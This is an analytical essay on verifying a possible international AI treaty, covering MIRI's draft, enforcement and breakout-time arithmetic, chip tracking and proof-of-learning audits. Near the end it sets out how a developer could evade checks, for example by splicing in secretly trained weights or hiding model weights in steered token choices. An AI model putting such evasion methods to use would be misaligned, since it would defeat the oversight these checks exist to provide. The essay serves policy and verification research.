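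Better training methods would weaken all these limits, so the agreement restricts research too. The restrictions cover research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered chips, and better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. MIRI worries about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, which is equivalent to about two years of normal progress at once.

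The rules on research would probably be the most intrusive. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside some former AI companies. MIRI considers this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. It concedes that a few people with ordinary computers might still develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. If Anyone Builds It would go further, restricting research into any kind of AI beyond machine learning and monitoring researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

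The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set an American precedent by making information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if private scientists produced it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. MIRI says that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and defends it here only because a limit on chips alone would not work.

### Who would be in charge

Under MIRI's draft, an executive council would make the main decisions. Its initial members would be the United States and China, which would both have to agree, and other powerful states might join later. A technical body would run the system day to day. It could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

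*If Anyone Builds It* proposes a treaty council with 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by the treaty's members. Most decisions would need only a simple majority. This is fairer to the rest of the world, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on matters they considered vital to their security.

The two drafts also differ in how widely they would share information. MIRI's technical body would pass everything it learned to both the American and the Chinese governments, whose intelligence services would make their own judgments. The sister draft's agency would keep information about approved training runs to itself unless it found a violation. This would expose fewer secrets to rivals, but each side would have to trust the agency's conclusions.

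MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. The draft spells out the stages mentioned earlier, without dates:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips and researching verification.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of major training runs.
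3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of monitoring chips.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on jobs and the balance of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence if that work succeeds.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up resembles part of the second stage, but Trump and Xi announced nothing in September or November like the cyber promise in the first stage.

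MIRI admits that under the final agreement, members would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

### Audits with a power to pause

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let AI development continue by default, which would make it easier to accept than a treaty that stops it. The treaty would require audits of models, information security and company governance for development above a compute threshold. A network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

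Much would depend on what an audit can show. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model's failure on a test is easier to interpret than its success. If a model cannot answer difficult biology questions, it probably can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them might still be no use to the amateur in a laboratory.

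Auditors would see many powerful models that they could not prove either safe or dangerous. A conditional treaty needs a rule for these cases, and the choice of rule could matter more than the threshold. If developers had to prove safety, as the AI policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose, the treaty would work much like a ban for now, whereas if auditors had to prove danger, it might rarely stop anything.

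The thresholds in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in about a month, to 10²⁵ FLOP. Existing law has been more permissive. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risks, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. Low thresholds provide a wide safety margin, but they also bring universities and small companies under international supervision. Most of the proposals would revise the threshold regularly. Miotti and Wasil would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so.

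### Pooling development in a joint project

Competitors could also end a race by building the technology together. Miotti and Wasil propose a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Bilge's joint laboratory would also work on safety. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors would set the limits by risk instead of computation. A joint laboratory would take over once the risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, and above an "unacceptable" level even the laboratory would have to wait for adequate safeguards.

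A joint project offers members a share of the benefits, which a ban does not, and gives them less reason to fear that a rival will build AGI first. But the government of the country hosting the project's computers could seize them, and scientists who learn the most advanced methods could take them home to a secret national project. A joint project would therefore still need the checks that a ban needs.

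MIRI's more basic objection is that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. Its draft would eventually allow a jointly monitored project, as one possible condition for lifting the ban. The disagreement is partly about timing. Supporters of a joint laboratory expect cautious scientists to solve the safety problem while they build more powerful systems, whereas MIRI wants the problem solved before anyone builds them.

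### Members, outsiders and withdrawal

MIRI estimates that if the United States and China were the only countries to pause, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI therefore drafted its treaty to discourage countries from staying out.

Only members could own or operate AI chips capable of contributing to superintelligence. Members would normally be allowed to buy these chips from one another, but exporters would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Exporting ordinary advanced processors, such as those in phones and laptops, to a non-member would also require authorisation. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although MIRI suggests ending that too if necessary. Governments that still refused to join could face sanctions.

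Chipmaking equipment would be harder to get than chips, even for members. A chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can produce chips for much longer, including after its owner leaves the agreement. The technical body would therefore assess the risk that each buyer would withdraw or pass the equipment on.

These incentives would work best on countries that import their chips, as nearly all do. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. MIRI suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

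Countries outside the council might reasonably object that they would have obligations but no vote. But MIRI's agreement would treat them better in one respect than the nuclear treaty, which let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. The United States and China would have to obey the same training ban as everyone else.

Under MIRI's proposal, members could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause with 90 days' notice. But MIRI's proposal would also require a departing country to surrender or disable its covered chips and its advanced chip-making equipment first, and other members could still use force against it afterwards. The terms are this strict because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and endured the sanctions that followed.

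The United States and China seem unlikely to follow these exit rules. A government that wanted to leave would have to give up the equipment that made leaving worthwhile. It might decide that openly violating the treaty was no worse than leaving by the rules, or it might hide chips before giving notice.

### After a violation comes to light

In his 1961 essay *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the prospect of detection deters a government from breaking a treaty only if it expects to lose by being caught. In 1936 Germany openly broke two treaties by sending troops into the Rhineland, and neither France nor Britain used force to stop it.

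The prisoner's dilemma described earlier assumed that a caught cheat always loses its advantage. Suppose instead that the other side responds effectively only with probability r, and that otherwise the cheat still gets 5. With a probability d of detection, the expected payoff from cheating is 5 − 3dr. Keeping the agreement yields 4, so it is better only if

d × r ≥ 1/3

Better sensors can deter a state only if it expects its rivals to respond to violations. If inspectors catch 80% of violations, governments must respond effectively at least 42% of the time. If inspectors catch half, governments must do so at least 67% of the time.

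The evidence will often be ambiguous. An unexplained power line might feed an aluminium smelter or a secret data centre, and undeclared chips might be spares. MIRI's draft avoids some disputes by counting broken chips as working ones and treating any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to establish whether a chip was broken or what a developer intended. But a company that carelessly exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by a little would formally be guilty of the gravest violation.

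A member that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the council could order a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and other members could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

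Penalties could begin with closer monitoring, the surrender of chips or sanctions. Members could also restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.

Because the council acts only by consensus, the United States could block inspections of American sites and penalties against itself, and China could do the same for its own sites and penalties. The formal procedure would therefore work against every country except the two whose cheating would matter most. Each could still use its own intelligence services and would have inspectors at the other's declared facilities, but not at hidden ones.

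If Anyone Builds It avoids this veto by requiring only a majority of its council to approve an inspection. Inspections are even harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop them. Both AI drafts let the accused country approve the individual inspectors, so it could delay an inspection even after losing the vote.

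### Breakout time

A response also has to come soon enough. Breakout time is the time a violator needs to reach a forbidden capability once it starts to cheat:

breakout time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though nobody knows the real figure. A state with 10,000 hidden chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, to train it. With 100,000 chips, it would need about 29 days.

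The other countries have to notice the project, agree on what it is and stop it within that time. In the following example, the five-day and one-day limits come from MIRI's draft, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Noticing the project after training begins | 60 |
| Waiting for an explanation | 5 |
| Agreeing to inspect | 14 |
| Getting access to the site | 1 |
| Inspecting it and analysing the results | 10 |
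| Agreeing on a response | 14 |
| Shutting down the chips | 7 |
| Total | 111 |

The response would stop the 10,000-chip project when it was 38% complete, but the 100,000-chip project would finish 82 days before the response could stop it. The steps after detection take 51 days, so other countries would have to discover the larger project at least 22 days before training began. This may be possible, because a site for 100,000 chips needs a large building and a lot of power, and its construction can be seen by satellite. A cluster of 30,000 chips might be more dangerous, since it would be easier to hide and would finish training in 96 days.

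At these speeds, 10,000 chips would cross the treaty's 10²⁴ limit in less than three days, long before the system became dangerous. Inspectors who discovered the project in its second month could therefore treat it as a violation without proving that the model was already a threat. But the time between crossing the limit and becoming dangerous shrinks as training methods improve. If they became three times as efficient in a year, the 10,000-chip project would need only 96 days to produce a dangerous system.

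A government could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors from its declared data centres. The other countries would know at once, but they might have very little time to act. A government that could run a million chips together would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

MIRI acknowledges that letting countries keep their chips might make breakout times too short. It estimates that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them. MIRI rejects dismantling because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, so it relies on monitoring and a firm response. Its proposed council could also limit chip production so that stocks did not grow too large.

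### Enforcement by force

MIRI's draft would allow "protective actions" if sanctions failed or there was no time to try them. These include sabotage by hackers, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence could act against members or non-members without the council's approval, and the council would review the action afterwards.

Such a treaty could cause the kind of war it is supposed to prevent. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, which might retaliate even if it had signed the treaty. The evidence could be wrong, or an attacker could use a minor violation as a pretext for crippling a rival's AI industry. Short breakout times make this worse, because a government that believes a rival could break out in 29 days may not want to wait for an inspection. The agreement would also require each country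 to gather its chips in registered locations, partly so that other countries could disable them more easily.

MIRI replies that the danger of force exists with or without a treaty. It argues that governments that understood superintelligence would be willing to attack a project to build it, so it is safer to state in advance what would provoke an attack. Under the draft, force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to change the other country's government or annex territory. Members would promise not to retaliate against a use of force that met these rules. MIRI thinks a credible threat would make force rarely necessary, and that the alternative, an unrestrained race, is even more dangerous.

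The reply is fairly convincing for a small state that tries to build superintelligence against the wishes of both great powers, but much weaker for the great powers themselves. MIRI cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. And a promise not to retaliate might not hold after an attack that killed hundreds of people, especially if the accused government denied the violation.

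The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, but training a model is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Members of an AI treaty might be able to consent to such strikes on their own territory, but they could not consent for countries that had not joined.

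MIRI mentions less violent safeguards to make withdrawal harder, but leaves most of them out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep running. Members could also put their most important data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew. A remote shutdown could take effect in minutes and need not kill anyone, so it would answer much of the objection about war and partly address the problem of short breakout times. But each country would have to let its main rival switch off computers that its economy depended on, and trust that hackers could not do the same.

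## Counting AI chips and finding hidden ones

A treaty's limits and penalties don't work on computers that inspectors don't know about, so most verification plans start by finding the chips. Chips are easier to count than algorithms or data, and Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) pointed out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that sellers can also refuse to supply them. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide, because 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity and a building that can remove the heat.

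Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the world's most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

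Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Such searches may fail, especially as developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors at the factory would record the serial number of every finished chip. They could compare the factory's output with its deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, and ask questions if it had received far more memory than its reported chips needed. Each sale or shipment would be added to the record, and owners would declare which data centre held which chips. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, install cameras to check that none left unannounced.

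They would not have to check every chip. If 1% of the chips registered at a large site are missing, checking 300 serial numbers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But this only works for chips that are on the register. To notice chips that never reached it, inspectors have to reconcile the totals for each country:

unexplained chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − confirmed scrap − chips counted

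Chip counts have already failed to match at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in a warehouse or in transit. The totals aren't enough to determine which, but the gap is a reason to investigate.

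The opening stock is the hardest of these numbers to establish, because no inspectors were present when companies made and sold the existing chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has tried to reconstruct it from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It has located only 15% of the total in specific data centres, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unexplained. Governments could do better because they can demand customs and sales records that Epoch cannot see.

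Even careful counts can contain mistakes. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had overstated the world total by about 5% because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from another category.

If inspectors could track every new chip, they would only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement, and those would gradually wear out.

### What 1% of the world's chips could train

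The figure of 20.2 million appears to be in H100-equivalents, the unit that Epoch uses to add up different kinds of chip. One H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the rated speed of one H100. Suppose that inspectors could account for 99% of the stock. The missing 1% would be 202,000 H100-equivalents, and by the formula for training compute given earlier, in 90 days they could perform

202,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

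That is about 600 times MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the assumed size of a dangerous run in the earlier breakout example. Both figures assume an H100's approximate speed for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the chip at almost twice that speed for less precise 8-bit numbers, so a developer who could train entirely in 8-bit might reach 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

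A data centre of this size is hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes one in Nebraska with about 199,000 H100-equivalents, which uses 237 MW for its computers and cost about $9 billion. A 1% gap in the chip count would probably consist of broken chips, spares and clerical errors spread across many countries. A violator would have to obtain a large share of the missing chips and use them together.

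Counting chips could not enforce a strict limit on its own. About 320 chips, or one in every 63,000 worldwide, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and a census is unlikely to be accurate enough to show that so few were missing.

### What smuggling shows

Smugglers have probably already moved about three times as much computing power as that 1%. The United States has banned exports of many advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's total. Its 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

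Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through a front company. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised the total to a median of 530,000. Epoch then estimated sales by dealers inside China, which gave 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. Epoch's central assumption is that investigators and reporters have detected only about a quarter of the diverted chips.

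Smuggling might be harder under a treaty. Selling these chips is currently legal inside China, and the Chinese government has no duty to help enforce American export rules. If it joined a treaty, it would have to report the chips and let inspectors look for them. But if the government itself smuggled chips, it could falsify customs records and protect the people involved, which private dealers cannot easily do.

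### Checking a chip's location remotely

Inspectors could check many more chips if they did not have to visit them. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers around the world send messages to a chip and time its replies. The chip signs each reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. For a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

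The method reveals only a chip's approximate location, which helps owners who want to keep their sites private. Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place, so Scher and Thiergart think the method probably requires more secure chips. A chip that never answers might be broken, switched off or hidden, so someone would have to go and look.

Congress may soon require something similar for American chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, that version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would also accept "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that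 a company could move chips before a scheduled visit, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

The industry resisted tracking at first. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips' location for US government audits.

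Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December leaders in both houses had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

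Such a law would give officials useful practice, but a treaty would also have to cover chips that stay in the United States and chips that China makes. China would have little reason to trust reports from American software, so engineers from both countries would have to examine any system that a treaty relied on.

### Satellites and electricity records

The search for unregistered chips usually starts with satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as distinguishing features of AI data centres. A series of images also shows when builders clear the land and put on the roof. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with companies' announcements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. Satellite images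 can therefore help inspectors check a government's declarations as well as find undeclared sites.

Small sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed every one below that size. The table gives their descriptions of different sites and the time each site, running at 40% of capacity, would need to reach the two training totals used above.

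| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers by an unusually small building | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Very large cooling plant and substations | 7 hours | 29 days |

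Satellites are thus a reasonable way to police a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, at least for now, because a site too small to recognise would need years to complete one. They work poorly for MIRI's limit, because a container of 100 chips could exceed it in under ten months.

Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can refuse to let them fly over its territory. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch points out that no picture of a building shows who is using the computers inside, and warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

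Electricity records can narrow the search because a data centre's demand stays high and steady, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady demand too. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, some using as much as 500 MW. A site with 100 chips needs no more power than a mid-sized shop or office, of which there are millions. Inspectors would also depend on utilities for honest records, and a site with its own power station might not appear in them.

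All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research suggests.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether AI chips could be hidden on the seabed. Satellites are unlikely to detect the heat from such a site except in shallow, calm water, and listening devices might do only slightly better. Construction would be much easier to notice because it involves large shipyards and a small fleet of specialised ships. Teague and colleagues think a cheat would be more likely to use underground sites or disguised factories.

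Large training runs also need frequent repairs, which are very difficult under water. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 a day. On land, a hidden site of that size would need a permanent repair crew, any of whom might reveal it.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

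Baker and colleagues place more weight on people than on satellite images, which they class as a less robust supplement. Three of their six layers of verification depend on personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

A whistleblower can report things that no camera outside the building could record, such as what the computers are for. The chance that someone will report a secret depends largely on how many people know it and how loyal they are. If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 92% with 500 people and 22% with 50. A government could lower that chance by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them very little.

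Rewards and protection might encourage more people to come forward. The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in 2026, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10–30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A $100 million fine would earn an informant at least $10 million. The bill would also provide confidentiality and forbid employers to retaliate. An engineer on a secret Chinese or American government project would risk prison by reporting it, so a treaty programme would need a confidential way to contact inspectors and perhaps asylum for the engineer's family.

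Inspectors could interview staff without waiting for anyone to come forward. For example, they could separately ask an electrician, a purchasing manager and a researcher about the same month's work and compare their answers. Interviews fail if the staff know nothing about the violation or have rehearsed a consistent story. Baker and colleagues think better lie detectors might help one day but warn that governments could abuse them.

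Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other side's permission, by recruiting agents, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI compute. But intelligence findings may be hard to use, because an agency with a source inside a secret project will not want to reveal that source, and other treaty members may not believe an accusation without proof. Spying on declared sites could also make a government less willing to admit inspectors, as CIA infiltration of the inspection teams did in Iraq.

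Using several methods together helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellites have a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, staff 40% and intelligence agencies 30%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the methods are less independent than the calculation assumes, because a smaller site has lower power use, fewer staff and less communication. If making the site smaller halves each chance, the combined chance falls to 49%.

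### How much a state could hide

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, imagines a joint American and Chinese system for regulating AI. A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* gives the group's estimate of how much computing power China could hide. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments were competent, it could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% confidence range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

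At today's scale, the range is about 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. The smaller amount could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months and the larger in ten days. Yet in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, is fairly relaxed about a hidden 1.5%. He reports the group's calculation that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. Presumably this is because improving AI takes many large experiments as well as one long training run.

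Hiding 1% of AI chips would defeat a treaty that bans every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, but might be tolerable under one that only has to stop a secret project from overtaking everyone else. The second kind of treaty works only if declared projects stay well ahead and the secret project makes no sudden breakthrough.

China's own chips make such estimates less certain. Epoch's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had bought legally or produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A 10% error in that figure would be 120,000 H100-equivalents, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, notes that estimates of China's total vary widely. The uncertainty will probably grow if American controls push China to rely more on its own factories, such as SMIC's. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, and two other bills in the defence package would tighten controls on newer chips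 and chipmaking equipment.

A treaty would need inspectors at SMIC with the same right to count chips as inspectors at TSMC. Each chip China makes before they arrive adds to the stock they would have to reconstruct from China's own records.

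## Checking what declared chips compute

Inspectors who have found and counted a country's AI chips still need to know what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues divide this into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the owner did the work it declared, and that this work used the chips' full capacity, so nothing else ran. Without the second check, a company could keep perfect records of a permitted training run while using a tenth of its chips for an undeclared, forbidden one.

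The prover is the party that has to show compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Because of the transparency–security tradeoff, most proposals try to let the verifier confirm a few facts without seeing the prover's model weights, training methods or customers' data.

### One training run, from record to verdict

An agreement might permit the run in the earlier example, which uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, as long as the developer sticks to approved code and leaves out data on how to make dangerous pathogens.

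The developer saves a snapshot of the model's weights about every 13 minutes, which divides the run into 10,000 segments. It also keeps the code and data for each segment, in the order it used them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method based on such records, called proof-of-learning.

As the run proceeds, the developer sends the verifier a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The hash reveals practically nothing about the file, but any change to the file would produce a different hash, so the developer can't secretly rewrite its records later. Researchers call this committing to the records.

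The verifier then chooses 300 segments at random, and the developer takes their files to a small computing facility that both sides have examined. Computers there check that the files match the hashes. They load the snapshot from the start of each segment, repeat the training on the recorded data and compare the result with the next snapshot. They can also search the data for forbidden material or run safety tests on the model, but the facility releases only the verdict.

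Power sensors or network monitors at the data centre show whether the chips did more work than the developer declared. The run passes if the segments match and the readings show that the chips could have done little undeclared work.

If a fraction q of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one, as in the earlier example of missing serial numbers. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to records of a data centre's traffic and calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding a false record if only 0.1% of them are false. The number of checks needed does not depend on the number of records, so spot checks are practical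 even for very large runs.

The amount of computation needed for checking depends on the length of each segment. Repeating 300 of the 10,000 segments takes 3% of the original computation, which would take a facility with 1,000 similar chips 27 days. If the developer saved a snapshot every 78 seconds instead, the same number of checks would take under three days. But the developer would have to store 100,000 snapshots, which is 100,000 terabytes for a one-terabyte model, for as long as the agreement required.

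### What random checks can miss

The 95% figure assumes that the developer commits to its records before it knows which segments the verifier will choose. It also assumes that missing files count as false ones, because otherwise the developer could avoid a check by claiming that a disk had failed. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do.

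The verifier must also be able to tell whether a segment is false by repeating it and comparing the results. If the verifier detects only half of the false segments it repeats, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one, and it needs about 600 to restore the chance to 95%.

More seriously, the formula counts all false segments equally, however much each one matters. A developer could train a model secretly elsewhere and insert its weights as a snapshot in the middle of the declared run. Only the segment leading up to that snapshot would be false, and 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of including it. But the weights would change abruptly at that point, and the trusted facility could look for such changes by comparing every snapshot with the next, which takes far less computation than repeating the training. A developer could disguise the change by spreading it over 100 segments,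 but then 1% of the segments would be false, and random checks would probably find one.

Even a perfect match proves only that the recorded code and data produce the recorded result. A program labelled as a weather simulation might train a language model and still pass every rerun. Baker and colleagues therefore list testing for deceptive code and data among the unsolved research problems.

### When a repeated calculation gives a different answer

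Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004 and rounds that to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves the total at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that depends on how the software divides the work. An honest developer's rerun may therefore differ slightly from the original, and in training the differences can grow with each step. The verifier could accept small differences, but a dishonest developer could then hide something in them.

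Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data a developer could hide in a model's answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and choose each one partly at random. A developer could steer those choices so that ordinary answers to customers carry a coded message, such as the weights of a model it trained in secret. With no checks, each token could carry about 17 bits of hidden data. Checking the answers by rerunning the model with the same random numbers cuts this to roughly 0.1 bits, judging by one test on a mid-sized open model.

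That still adds up to a lot in a large data centre. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden message could carry 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the chips are always busy and that the cheat controls every answer.

The better solution is to make calculations repeat exactly. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that a model's answers already repeat exactly in many systems if the chips, the software and the number of requests handled together stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for one of its leading models that gives identical results however many requests the chips handle at once, apparently with little loss of speed. The verifier would still need detailed records of how the prover ran the model, and either the same kind of chip or a program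 that imitates the chip's rounding.

### Accounting for the chips' full capacity

The verifier can estimate spare capacity by subtracting the work the prover declared from the work the chips could have done. The estimate is sensitive to small errors. Our example run used 40% of the chips' rated speed. If a good engineering team could have reached 45%, the declared training would have taken only 80 days, leaving ten days in which the chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other work, four times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

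When the trusted facility reruns a segment, it also measures how much time and electricity the declared work needs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that a verifier that can rerun the declared work can use power readings to set a much tighter upper limit on hidden computation.

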